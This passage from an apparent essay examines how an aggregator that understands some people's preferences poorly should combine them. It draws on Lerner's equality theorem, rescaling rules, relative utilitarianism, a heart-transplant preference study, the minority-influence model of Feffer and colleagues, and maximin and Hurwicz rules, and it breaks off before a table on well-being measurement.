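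Learning the second person's *a* would still raise expected utility, by 0.6 for the second person and 0.3 for the first. Both therefore lose, on average, from the aggregator's ignorance, whereas in the pair with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the poorly understood person bore nearly all of the loss. But a second person who gets little from money benefits from this ignorance, since they receive $50 instead of $20.

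In the last row, which reproduces the newcomers' problem, the good is as likely to harm the second person as to benefit them. Their expected utility is therefore zero whatever share they get, and the aggregator gives everything to the first person. In Lerner's problem, money harms nobody. The aggregator is unsure how much people want it but certain that they do, so, given its prior, it does better to give everyone some. A board with a symmetric prior about the lift and the insulation is unsure even of the direction of a household's preference. Money can also be divided, whereas the co-operative must either build the whole lift or not build it.

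Even when money is being divided, knowing how much each person needs to survive can leave somebody with nothing. Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, gives an example in which two people divide a total of 1. The first person needs nothing, and the second needs some fraction of the total to stay alive. Each gets a utility of 1 − exp(−x) from any amount x above their need, and death counts as zero. If the second person needs 30% of the total, meeting that need and splitting the rest equally gives a welfare of 0.59, while giving everything to the first person and letting the second die gives 0.63. Letting the second person die gives the higher welfare whenever their need exceeds about 24% of the total.

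The third assumption fails here because a person's first dollars achieve nothing until there are enough to ensure survival, and only then do further dollars become valuable. Tesfatsion recovers a form of equality by requiring the aggregator to meet everyone's needs first. If it can, and its beliefs about tastes are symmetric, splitting the remainder equally maximizes expected welfare. The requirement comes from a separate principle of fairness, not from maximizing total welfare, unless we count death as infinitely bad.

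In *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, Milton Friedman (1947) objects that Lerner's case for equality depends entirely on ignorance. He supposes that someone invents a way to measure how much people enjoy their income and finds a hundred Americans who enjoy it enormously more than anyone else. Maximizing the total might then require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient "pleasure machine". Friedman doubts that Lerner would accept this, and concludes that equality is a more fundamental aim than total satisfaction. His objection reverses the newcomers' complaint that the board knows too little about them, because people who get little out of money lose when the aggregator learns this about them.

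### Does ignorance justify even odds?

Critics have mostly attacked the fourth assumption. Stewart quotes the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1950 that from complete ignorance "nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and J. de V. Graaff, who wrote in 1957 that there was no justification for assuming equal probabilities. If they are right, the board can't justify starting from even odds about a newcomer, and an expected gap near zero isn't a neutral way to represent someone it knows nothing about.

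By contrast, Sinn (1980) argues that a decision maker with no information about which of n possibilities is true should give each a probability of 1/n. This rule fills a gap in the usual theory of rational choice, which requires people to assign probabilities and maximize expected utility but doesn't specify which probabilities to assign.

The probabilities this rule assigns depend on how we list the possibilities. With "wants the lift" and "wants the insulation" on the list, each gets a probability of one half. If the board splits the first into "wants the lift for a wheelchair" and "wants the lift for a pushchair", the lift gets two thirds. This is less of a difficulty in Lerner's problem, because swapping two people about whom we know nothing should make no difference. The lift and the insulation aren't interchangeable in the same way, so the board has less reason to assign even odds than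 Lerner does.

Small departures from even odds can greatly change the best division. In an example of Stewart's, two people divide $100. One gets a utility of x from x dollars and the other gets √x, but the aggregator does not know which is which. At even odds, equal division is best. If the aggregator is 51% confident that the first person gets x, the best division gives that person about $73, and at 60% it gives them about $98. The example is extreme because one person's utility rises by the same amount with every dollar. If the utilities of y dollars are √y and 3√y instead, a person with a 60% chance of having the larger one gets only $60.

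Friedman offers a proof that avoids such probabilities. He sorts people into classes with identical capacities to enjoy income and assumes that income is statistically independent of capacity, so every class has the same average income. Within a class, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one always raises total welfare, so everybody in it should get the same income. Since the classes have equal averages, everybody in society should get the same income. The proof replaces an assumption about what the aggregator believes with an assumption about the world. That assumption may be false, because if rich people have learned to enjoy expensive things that poor people haven't, income and capacity are related.

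The aggregator can also do without probabilities. Sen proved a version of the theorem for an aggregator that follows maximin, choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. This version replaces the assumption of equal probabilities with two weaker assumptions, that any of the utility functions might belong to any person and that no utility function falls without limit. The proof adds little to the first one. Equal division yields the same welfare however the utility functions are matched to people. That welfare is at least as high as any other division's average over all matchings, so it is at least as high as that division's worst case. McManus, Walton and colleagues (1972) wrote *Distributional Equality and Aggregate Utility* to give the theorem a sound foundation after Lerner and two of his critics had rejected each other's proofs. Stewart credits them with a maximin result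 as well.

Maximin is a very cautious rule, and this argument for equality doesn't apply to the board's decision about the lift. Equal division is safe because welfare under it doesn't depend on who has which utility function. Neither of the board's projects is safe in this way, because the welfare it produces depends on which households want it.

Thistle (2007), in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism*, relaxes several of Lerner's assumptions at once, including equal probabilities. Thistle finds that the less we assume about measuring utilities and comparing them between people, the more we need to know about who has which utility function.

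### Ignorance as a set of probabilities

Stewart still uses probabilities but drops the assumption that an ignorant aggregator must settle on a single probability distribution. On the theory of imprecise probabilities, a set of distributions can represent the aggregator's uncertainty. A completely ignorant aggregator rules out none of them, so its probability that a given person has a given utility function is the entire range from 0 to 1.

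An option then has a range of expected welfare instead of a single figure. In the example with utilities of x and √x, equal division gives a welfare of 57.07 whoever is who. Giving one person $99.75 and the other 25 cents gives 100.25 if the first person has the utility of x and 10.24 if the second does, so its expected welfare could be anything between those figures. Stewart considers six rules for choosing in such cases. All of them agree with ordinary expected welfare when the set contains only one distribution, but with complete ignorance they disagree:

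| Rule | What it permits | Permits equal division? | Permits $99.75 and 25 cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The option with the highest minimum expected welfare | Yes | No |
| Γ-maximax | The option with the highest maximum expected welfare | No | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under at least one distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximality | Any option unless some other one beats it under every distribution | Yes | Yes |
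| Interval dominance | Any option whose maximum is at least as high as every other option's minimum | Yes | Yes |
| E-admissibility, then Γ-maximin | The most cautious of the E-admissible options | Yes | No |

Stewart proves that, under Sen's assumptions about welfare, five of the six rules always permit equal division, and only Γ-maximax may forbid it. So Little and Graaff were wrong that nothing follows from complete ignorance, but partly right about Lerner, because most of the rules that permit equal division don't require it.

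The permissive rules allow very unequal divisions. In this example, E-admissibility permits every division that leaves each person at least 25 cents, because the best division shifts gradually from one extreme to the other as the probability goes from 0 to 1. If the utilities are x and x/2, it permits giving one person the whole $100. An aggregator could follow such a rule and still give nearly everything to the same person each time.

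Stewart also considers a stronger aversion to inequality, in which social welfare is strictly concave and so strictly penalizes unequal utilities. He shows that Γ-maximin and the combined rule then permit only equal division, while the other four rules can still permit very unequal shares. He leaves open what to conclude. Egalitarians may be encouraged that equal division can still be permitted under such severe ignorance, or we may decide that permitting an ignorant aggregator to choose a division doesn't make that division fair.

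Complete ignorance of this kind also keeps an aggregator from learning from noisy answers. If the set contains every distribution, it still contains practically every distribution after any amount of noisy evidence. A distribution that starts with odds of a million to one against a newcomer wanting the lift still makes it very unlikely after seven ticks, and for any number of ticks there is a more extreme starting distribution that does the same. Stewart says that this doesn't matter in Lerner's problem, where the aggregator chooses once and never learns, but it matters for the board, which would have to treat a newcomer with seven ticks like one who had never returned a form.

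A narrower set avoids this. Suppose the board thinks the initial probability that a newcomer wants the lift is between 20% and 80%, and leaves its figures for the long-standing households unchanged. After one tick from each newcomer, the sum of all five expected gaps ranges from −12.7, which favours insulation, to +1.4, which favours the lift. The original total of −4.8 came from choosing the midpoint, 50%, which the board's evidence doesn't single out. With a surplus of seven ticks for the lift from each newcomer, the sum is positive across the whole range, so the board should build the lift.

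## Rules that rescale or equalize influence

The board could also keep its estimates and change how it uses them. It could scale up the expected welfare differences between options for people it understands poorly, give each person one vote based on its best guess of what they prefer, or draw lots to decide whose preferences to follow. All of these rules reduce expected total welfare somewhat, and some do surprisingly little for the people they are meant to help.

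Take the pair with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 again, with gaps that follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Suppose the aggregator multiplies each person's expected gap by a weight w and chooses A if the weighted sum is positive. The same steps as before then give

expected gain = √(2/π) × w × r / √(sum of everyone's w² × r)

The table applies this formula to three sets of weights and adds a lottery. Totals come from unrounded figures.

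| Rule | Weight | Gain with r = 0.9 | Gain with r = 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Equal variance | 1/√r | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Shrinkage undone | 1/r | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| A random person's best guess decides | none | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Expected gaps vary less from one decision to the next for someone the aggregator understands poorly. Their variance is 0.9 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. The equal-variance rule divides each person's expected gaps by √r, which raises both variances to 1. The 1/r rule makes a larger adjustment by dividing by r. Since an expected gap is r times the average of a person's answers, this restores the unadjusted average, and the aggregator adds up what people said. The lottery is the coin toss described earlier, which decides whose evidence to follow.

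### How much of the inequality is unavoidable

Even an aggregator that cared only about the second person couldn't get them very far. A policy specifies which option to choose for every possible set of answers, and a person's expected gain under any policy has an upper limit:

- The person gains their true gap when the policy picks A and minus their true gap when it picks B.
- The aggregator sees only the answers. Given the answers, the true gap is on average equal to the expected gap, so we can replace one with the other when we average over all decisions.
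- The best policy for this person therefore picks A whenever their expected gap is positive and B whenever it is negative. Their gain is then the average size of their expected gap, regardless of direction.
- Expected gaps follow a normal distribution with variance r, so their average size is √(2/π) × √r.

No rule that uses the same answers can give the two people more than their limits of 0.76 and 0.25, so the evidence alone creates a three-to-one ratio between their possible gains. Maximizing expected welfare increases the ratio of their gains to nine to one, and this additional factor of three comes from the choice of rule. The equal-variance rule gives each person 71% of their own limit, which returns the ratio to three to one.

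The 1/r rule removes the rest of the inequality, mostly by making the first person worse off. When the rule changes from expected welfare to equal variance, the first person loses 1.9 units for every unit the second gains. That loss rises to 4.9 units when the rule changes from equal variance to 1/r, because the second person is already close to their limit.

### Two principles behind the weights

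The weights 1/√r and 1/r may look arbitrary, but each follows from a familiar principle of fairness. To see why, write each person's gain as a share x of their own limit. Whatever policy the aggregator follows,

x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1

The proof uses the fact that, for any weights w₁ and w₂, the largest possible weighted total of gains is √(w₁²L₁² + w₂²L₂²), where L₁ and L₂ are the two limits. Any policy's gains can be written as x₁L₁ and x₂L₂. With weights x₁/L₁ and x₂/L₂, the policy's weighted total is x₁² + x₂², which can't exceed the largest possible total, √(x₁² + x₂²). Every number above 1 is larger than its square root, so x₁² + x₂² can't be above 1.

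The aggregator could also maximize the product of the two expected gains, called the Nash product after the mathematician John Nash, who used it to describe a fair bargain. Because the limits are fixed, this means maximizing x₁ × x₂. Under the constraint, that product is largest when the two shares are equal, at 71% each, which gives the equal-variance rule. The gains must be those from a whole policy, because in a single disputed decision one person gains and the other loses.

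The Nash product also appeals to anyone who shares Arrow's doubts about comparing welfare between people, because it needs no common unit of utility. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies the product for every policy by ten, so the best policy stays the same.

If the aggregator instead maximizes the smaller of the two gains, it gets the 1/r rule. That rule gives each person a gain of 0.24 and leaves no slack in the constraint, so any policy that gave one of them more would give the other less.

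In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for AI systems whose users have known utilities. The gains the system can deliver form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum gain is then equivalent to maximizing a weighted total, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. Maximizing the smallest gain is a special case. In data from 2,387 people who compared language-model answers, such guarantees lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for the loss.

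The 1/r rule gives the second person in the pair nine times the first person's moral weight, and the equal-variance rule gives them three times. These rules bring people's gains closer together by making their moral weights unequal, whereas an aggregator that maximizes expected welfare keeps moral weights equal and lets influence differ.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) provides evidence on whether the Nash product matches people's idea of a fair compromise. Online participants chose the best of three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, giving a sum of 203 and a product of 10,201. Another cut it by $51 for everybody, giving a smaller sum (153) but a larger product (132,651). Where sum and product disagreed, participants strongly preferred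 the proposal with the larger product. But the groups' gains were certain, and participants could see that one group would get almost nothing. People may be less bothered by an unequal chance of getting their way.

The product also depends on the baseline. It favours the equal-variance rule when the baseline is a coin toss. Fleurbaey's inequality-averse criterion counts everything people have, including what they had before the decisions. If both members of the pair start at 100 and face a hundred decisions, the equal-variance rule scores 135 on that criterion and maximizing expected welfare scores 138. So somebody who dislikes inequality can still reject the equal-variance rule if what matters to them is how people's lives go overall.

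### One vote per best guess

A simpler rule gives everybody one vote. The aggregator works out which option each person probably prefers, ignores how confident it is in each judgment, and follows the majority. With two people and a coin toss to settle ties, this rule is the same as the lottery. In larger groups it does better than the lottery, and the nine erratic choosers now outvote the clear one by nine to one.

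That result lowers expected welfare very little, because the expected totals for A and B were nearly equal. Closer votes cause larger losses. If six erratic choosers pick B while three others and the clear chooser pick A, the majority overrules the only person whose preference the aggregator knows with confidence. Over many decisions, the clear chooser's expected gain falls from 0.91 to 0.22. Each erratic chooser's rises from zero to 0.02, because they now get the option they prefer 51% of the time instead of 50%. The group's total expected gain falls by half.

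The group of ten whose preferences come in degrees shows the same thing:

| Rule | Person with r = 0.9 | Each of nine people with r = 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | 0.54 | 0.059 | 1.07 |
| Equal variance | 0.24 | 0.080 | 0.96 |
| Shrinkage undone (1/r) | 0.08 | 0.084 | 0.84 |
| One vote per best guess | 0.19 | 0.062 | 0.75 |
| A random person's best guess decides | 0.08 | 0.025 | 0.30 |

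Compared with maximizing expected welfare, giving each person one vote lowers the well-understood person's expected welfare by 0.35 and raises that of each of the others by 0.003. The lottery makes all ten people worse off than maximizing expected welfare does, including the nine it was supposed to help. Nine times out of ten, it follows the best guess about someone else's preference, which serves a person no better than a coin toss when preferences are independent. In a large group, an equal chance to decide therefore does little for a person unless many of the others want the same thing.

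### When the evidence is very weak

Rescaling a person's expected gap magnifies the errors in it along with the information. Under the 1/r rule, noise in the second person's answers accounts for 81% of the variance in the pair's sum. If that person's reliability falls to 0.001, both people's gains fall to about 0.03, so one person with nearly meaningless answers can make almost every decision random.

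The equal-variance rule reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. At a reliability of 0.001, the first person still gains 0.54 and the second gains 0.02. The first would gain 0.76 if the aggregator ignored the second, so including the second person reduces the first person's gain by 0.22 to give the second 0.02.

Both rules break down at r = 0 because they would have to divide by zero. The expected gap of someone who has left no evidence is zero, so no multiplier can change it. The aggregator can leave such people out, but then the first person's gain jumps from 0.54 when the second has given one very uninformative answer to 0.76 when the second has given none. Rescaling therefore does nothing for newcomers who never return a form, who have the least influence of all.

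Large multipliers also give people a reason to seem harder to understand than they are. Suppose the board uses the 1/r rule to set each household's weight from its record on old surveys, and two households both answer carefully about the lift, with a reliability of 0.9. If their records are equally good, each gains 0.54. If one of them filled in the old surveys carelessly and has a recorded reliability of 0.1, its weight is nine times the other's, and it gains 0.75 while the other gains 0.08. A household that expected this would answer at random on subjects it didn't care about and carefully on decisions that mattered to it.

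The trick stops working if the board calculates each weight from the evidence about the decision at hand. Under both rules, a person's gain then rises with their reliability, which gives them an incentive to be clear. But these weights change whenever new answers arrive, which causes a different problem.

### Plans that the board abandons

Suppose the board follows the equal-variance rule and will choose between the lift and the insulation tomorrow. Only two households are affected. The first has a reliability of 0.9 and an expected gap of −0.9, in favour of insulation. The second is a newcomer that has given one answer, +2, so its reliability is 0.1 and its expected gap is +0.2. Eight more answers from the newcomer will arrive overnight and raise its reliability to 0.5.

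Today, the weights are 1.05 for the first household and 3.16 for the newcomer. The first household contributes −0.95 to the sum, so the board plans to build the lift if the newcomer's expected gap turns out to exceed 0.3.

Tomorrow, the nine answers average +1, which gives an expected gap of +0.5. Under the plan, the board should build the lift. But the newcomer's weight has fallen to 1.41, so it contributes only +0.71. The sum is −0.24, and the board installs the insulation.

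The board knew in advance that the newcomer's reliability would rise to 0.5, and it had already decided how to respond to every possible set of answers. Yet it breaks its plan whenever the newcomer's expected gap ends up between 0.30 and 0.67, which has a 21% chance of happening. The board would therefore pay someone today to hold it to its plan, though by tomorrow it would pay to be released.

An aggregator that maximizes expected welfare doesn't have this problem, because its weights are 1 on both days. It would plan to build the lift if the newcomer's expected gap exceeded 0.9, and would still choose to do so tomorrow.

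Other ways of rescaling have the same difficulty. *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a post on rescaling utilities before adding them, notes that dividing a utility by a scaling factor after learning a fact gives a different result, on average, from dividing it beforehand. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) proves that, given some mild conditions, a group can maximize expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule only if it combines its members' values linearly. The equal-variance rule meets this condition at any one time because it takes a weighted sum. It fails over time because its weights change, whereas the weights in Harsanyi's theorem stay fixed.

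If the board fixed its weights today and never revised them, it would keep to its plans but could create a new inequality. Suppose the newcomer stays for years and becomes as well understood as the first household, with a reliability of 0.9. Under today's weights, the newcomer would then gain 0.72 per decision and the first household 0.24, and the board could no longer justify the gap by unequal knowledge of their preferences.

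### Scaling everyone from zero to one

Relative utilitarianism gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1, then adds up the utilities across people. Economists had this rule long before anyone applied it to software. According to Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow discussed it in 1951 and credited it to Abraham Kaplan, and Dhillon and Mertens gave it its name in 1999.

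Whether scaling helps the newcomers depends on when the board does it. The board can first scale each utility function a newcomer might have and then average the results. A newcomer who wants the lift has a gap of +1 and one who wants insulation has a gap of −1, so after one tick a newcomer's expected gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A long-standing household's expected gap is −0.9. The sum for three newcomers and two long-standing households is 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.9 = −1.2, so the board installs insulation, as it did without scaling.

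The board can also average first and scale afterwards. A newcomer's expected gap of +0.8 then becomes +1, and a long-standing household's −3.6 becomes −1. The sum is +1, so the board builds the lift. With only two options, scaling afterwards is the same as giving each person one vote based on the board's best guess, so it has the same drawbacks.

Critics of relative utilitarianism have mostly raised other objections, which apply even when the board knows everyone's preferences. Luce and Raiffa imagined a rich person and a poor person facing gambles over $1. The rule assigns winning the dollar a value of 1 for both, although it presumably matters more to the poor person. Defenders such as Isbell and Segal reply that the rule isn't meant to measure how much people enjoy things. It treats everyone's best option as equally important because they think that is fair.

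Arrow's objection is that adding an option can change how the others rank. Suppose the board knows that each of the three newcomers is at 54 with the lift and 50 with the insulation, and that the two long-standing households have the reverse. If each household's figures are scaled from 0 to 1, the lift wins by three to two. Then somebody proposes a third project, which would flood the newcomers' flats and leave them at 5, while the other households stayed at 50. A newcomer's scale now runs from 5 to 54, so the difference between the lift and the insulation shrinks to 4/49, or 0.08. The three newcomers together now count for only 0.24 in favour of the lift, against 2 for the insulation, so the insulation wins even though nobody would choose the project that changed the result.

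Fleurbaey and Zuber also object that the rule counts cautious people as better off than bold people with the same income, although we usually think of risk aversion as a burden. This happens because all utility curves run from 0 at the worst income to 1 at the best, and a more cautious person's curve lies higher at every income in between. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose giving everyone's curve the same height and slope at the poverty line instead. Their scale stays the same when somebody adds an option. It provides a common unit but doesn't address the aggregator's ignorance. If a board applied it to every utility function a newcomer might have, the average would still be near zero.

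*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends a different scale, on which everyone's utilities have the same variance across the options, as the most plausible way to give everybody "equal say". Here too, the effect depends on whether scaling comes before or after estimation. In the examples with normally distributed gaps, everybody's true gaps already have a variance of 1, so scaling the true utilities changes nothing, and people with an equal say in this sense can still have very different amounts of influence. Scaling the aggregator's estimates across many decisions instead produces the 1/√r weights.

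A better scale wouldn't escape all these objections. The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* considers ways of scaling utilities that never select an option when another would be better for everyone. It notes that unless one person dictates the result, every such method sometimes rewards lying and can be swayed by irrelevant options, such as the project that floods the flats.

### Averaging preferences of equal length

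The 2026 heart-transplant study applied a rule of this kind to real people's preferences by scaling each participant's vector of weights to a length of 1 before averaging. The 26 participants, all members of academic communities, were asked to compare pairs of outcomes for the whole transplant system. Each outcome was described by six numbers, such as the years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list.

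Scaling matters most when an aggregator is less certain about some participants' vectors than others'. Suppose it considers two unit vectors at right angles equally likely to describe a participant. Their average has a length of 0.71, so an aggregator that maximized expected welfare would give this participant less influence. Scaling the average back to length 1 restores that influence, much as the equal-variance rule does.

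*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* reduces the need for such scaling by using an algorithm that kept choosing questions for each participant until its estimate was within a fixed distance of the participant's true vector, assuming consistent answers. Participants needed between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40. But the researchers removed everybody who gave up early, after about eight questions on average. Like the newcomers who never return a form, these people had no vector, so scaling couldn't help them.

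Predictability also varied among those who finished. On ten further questions each, the fitted vectors predicted 76% of answers on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between participants. All the vectors had a length of 1, so participants counted equally however well their vectors predicted their answers.

Neither the scale the researchers used nor the alternative they mention is neutral between people with one priority and people with several. They note that they could have scaled each vector so that its six weights added up to 1. That would have shortened the vector of someone who cares equally about all six numbers to a length of 0.41, while the vector of someone who cares about only one would have kept its length of 1.

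The researchers then designed an allocation policy to maximize the average utility function. In simulations it achieved 95% of the best possible score, compared with 66% for the current American policy. Because the score is the average utility, these figures don't show how individual participants fared or whether those with unusual priorities benefited.

### Why equal lengths don't give proportional influence

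Minorities can do badly under this method even if the aggregator knows everybody's preferences exactly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) models a population with a majority and a minority. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, every vector has length 1, and the aggregator chooses using the average of everyone's vectors. The paper criticizes the Moral Machine system, but its model is closer to the heart-transplant study because its vectors all have the same length.

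Feffer and colleagues ask how often the minority gets its way when the two groups disagree. If options vary equally in all directions, the groups disagree on a share of choices equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180°. The minority wins a share of these disputes equal to the angle between the majority's vector and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

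| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of disputes, and its share falls as the groups' views move apart. A group of 30% wins a dispute only if its utility gap is more than 7/3 times as large as the majority's. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, their gaps are about the same size on every choice, so the minority rarely wins.

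Disputes differ in importance, so it isn't obvious that the minority should win 30% of them. When the angle between the two groups' preference vectors is 90°, the average vector gives the minority 39% of what it would gain if it decided everything. Letting a randomly drawn person decide would give it only 30% of that gain, even though it would win 30% of disputes, because it would win important and trivial disputes equally often. At 120°, this lottery is slightly better for the minority than averaging, but the minority's gains are below zero under both methods, so it would prefer a coin toss. Counting the disputes each group wins therefore makes averaging look worse than it is when the groups' concerns are largely unrelated, and is a better guide when the groups are opposed.

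These figures also assume honest reports. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence by exaggerating. When the groups are 90° apart, for example, the majority can report a vector turned 25° away from its true one, on the side opposite the minority, and the average of all reports then points exactly where the majority wants. The minority now loses every dispute and can't do better by changing its honest report. They prove that the same happens in every equilibrium, meaning any pair of reports that neither group could improve on by changing its own. For a minority of 30%, an equilibrium exists as long as the groups are less than about 155° apart.

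Taking the median of the reported weights on each feature, instead of the average, removes the incentive to exaggerate in this model. But the median report always comes from the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone reports honestly.

The lottery does much better here than it did for ten people with unrelated preferences. The minority wins exactly 30% of disputes, and nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks that person. Feffer and colleagues report the usual objections that a lottery leaves too much to chance, ignores everyone it doesn't pick, and seems unsuitable for momentous decisions.

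Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the first objection is weaker for an AI system that makes many decisions. The system can draw a new person for each decision, which gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one person permanently. In many cases, a single model with partly random answers can reproduce these results, so the system doesn't need a separate model for each person.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the lottery's loss of welfare has no upper limit. Suppose 99 people prefer the lift by 0.01 each, and one person prefers the insulation by 2. The insulation is better by 1.01 in total, but the lottery picks the lift 99% of the time. In four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donation, driving dilemmas and language-model answers, they found that the lottery lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare, because conflicts like this didn't arise. Their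 calculations treat each person's fitted preferences as the true ones, so they leave out the further loss when the lottery picks someone whose preferences the aggregator has guessed wrong.

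## Rules that guard against the worst case

Rescaling changes how much an estimate counts, but the aggregator still has to trust its estimates. A more cautious aggregator could list everything that a person might want and look for an option that turns out tolerably in every case. Decision theory offers several rules for doing this:

- Maximin considers the worst-off person in the worst possible case, and picks the option under which that person does best.
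- Minimax regret considers total welfare. An option's regret in a given case is how far its total falls short of the best total available in that case. The aggregator picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- The Hurwicz rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, scores an option as (1 − α) × its worst possible result + α × its best possible result. An α of 0 is pure caution and an α of 1 is pure optimism.

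Suppose an aggregator chooses between A, B and a compromise, C, for two people. The first is known to value A at 1, B at −1 and C at 0.8. The second values C at 0 and is equally likely to value A at 1 and B at −1 or A at −1 and B at 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if the unknown person prefers A | 2 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Total if the unknown person prefers B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected total | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
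| Largest regret | 0.8 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Lowest utility that either person might get | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Maximizing expected welfare and minimax regret both lead to A. Maximin leads to C, because nobody can end up below 0 under C. The Hurwicz rule, applied to the totals, scores A at 2α and C at 0.8, so it favours C when α is below 0.4 and A when α is above 0.4.

Minimax regret does little for a person whose preferences are unknown, because with two options it depends only on the midpoint of the range of possible total utility gaps. Suppose the options are A and B, and the sum of everyone's utility gaps (utility from A minus utility from B) could be anything from −3 to +5. Choosing A risks a regret of 3 and choosing B risks a regret of 5, so the aggregator picks A. In general, it picks A whenever the midpoint of the range is above zero. If people's preferences can occur in any combination, that midpoint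 is the sum of the midpoints of their individual ranges. A person whose gap might be +1 or −1 has a midpoint of zero and adds nothing to the sum, just as if the aggregator had averaged over even odds.

The co-operative's newcomers have even less influence under this rule than under expected welfare. Suppose the board ignores any possibility it considers at most 5% likely. Each long-standing household then has a gap of −4, while each newcomer's gap could still be +4 or −4, which has a midpoint of 0. The midpoints add up to −8, so the board installs insulation. The newcomers' three ticks for the lift add nothing to the total, whereas they added 2.4 in the board's original calculation.

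### Protection without a voice

Maximin's choice of C protects the unknown person from a loss but doesn't raise their expected utility. Under A they would get +1 or −1 with equal probability, and under C they get 0 for certain. The known person gives up 0.2 to remove that risk. Half the time the unknown person prefers A, and then both people would be better off with A than with C.

C also wins whatever the unknown person answers. Suppose their ticks are as noisy as the newcomers', so that each one matches their real preference 60% of the time. If the aggregator maximizes expected welfare, one tick for B brings the expected total for A down from 1 to 0.8, level with C. A second tick brings it down to 0.62, and the aggregator switches to C. Under maximin, no number of ticks changes anything, because both possibilities stay on the list however unlikely one of them becomes. If the aggregator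 strikes off possibilities below 5%, a surplus of eight ticks for A finally moves it from C to A, but the first seven have no effect. (The rule that maximizes the smaller expected gain responds to evidence sooner, because it averages over what each person might want before it compares people.)

Without C, maximin can't choose between A and B, since somebody might end up at −1 under either. A natural way to break the tie is to look at the other person as well. The other person gets 1 in A's worst case but −1 in B's, so A wins and the known person decides the outcome again. If the aggregator tosses a coin instead, neither person gains anything on average.

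Maximin therefore helps an unknown person only if one of the options is safe for them, as equal division is in Sen's theorem. Neither of the board's projects is safe for the newcomers.

Even when a safe option exists, choosing it can cause a large loss. If the known person valued C at −0.9 instead of 0.8, maximin would still favour C, because −0.9 is better than −1. The known person would lose 1.9 compared with A so that the unknown person could avoid a risk. Minimax regret would reject C, because C's largest regret would be 2.9 and A's would be zero.

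Unlike a utilitarian sum, maximin requires an aggregator to know how well off people are, not just how much they would gain or lose. If the unknown person is much better off to begin with, so that we add 10 to all their utilities, the known person is the worst-off in every case and maximin picks A. Choices based on totals or regrets don't change.

### When uncertainty counts as being badly off

Governments that give priority to the worst-off need to know how well off people are, but some people can't say how well off they are. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, apply the Hurwicz rule to this problem. They measure well-being by equivalent income, which is the income that, combined with perfect health and perfect social relations, would make a person as well off as they are now.

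Someone who lives on €1,800 a month with a bad back might consider €1,200 in perfect health just as good, which makes €1,200 their equivalent income. Someone else might be unable to rank their own life against any healthy, sociable life with an income between €800 and €1,600, so their equivalent income is that whole interval. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) used preferences like these to derive an incomplete ordering of who is better off, but a government that must decide whom to support usually needs a complete one.

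Burone and Decancq propose four axioms for turning intervals into a complete ranking:

1. People with the same interval are equally well off.
2. If both of one person's bounds are at least as high as another's, that person is at least as well off.
3. Widening an interval at both ends leaves well-being unchanged if α times the rise in the upper bound equals 1 − α times the fall in the lower bound.
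4. If a person's two bounds coincide, their well-being equals that income.

They prove that the only measure that satisfies all four is

well-being = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound

To see how the axioms lead to the formula, suppose α is 0.25 and a person's equivalent income is exactly €1,000. By the fourth axiom, their well-being is 1,000. If the interval then widens to run from €800 to €1,600, the upper bound rises by 600 and the lower bound falls by 200. Since 0.25 × 600 = 0.75 × 200, the third axiom keeps well-being at 1,000, and the formula gives the same figure.

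The linear formula depends mainly on the third axiom. The square root of the product of the two bounds would satisfy the other three. Burone and Decancq acknowledge that they deliberately assume a linear formula with the same α for everybody, so that the moral choice is visible in a single number. The axioms do not determine the value of α.

They then measured how much the choice matters, using a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults in February 2022. Each respondent compared their own life with an imaginary one that had perfect health and social relations but only half their income. The imaginary income fell in the next round if they preferred the imaginary life and rose if they preferred their own. Each answer halved the interval, so ten answers could narrow a range of €1,800 to less than €2. Respondents could also answer "Don't know", which ended the questions and left the interval at its current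 width.

About 26% of respondents did this. They took longer to give this answer than people took to make a definite choice, and people in worse health gave it more often. Burone and Decancq infer that most of them found the comparison difficult. However, people who called the questions unclear also gave this answer more often, so confusion may explain some of these responses.

The table describes the tenth of respondents with the lowest well-being under different values of α:

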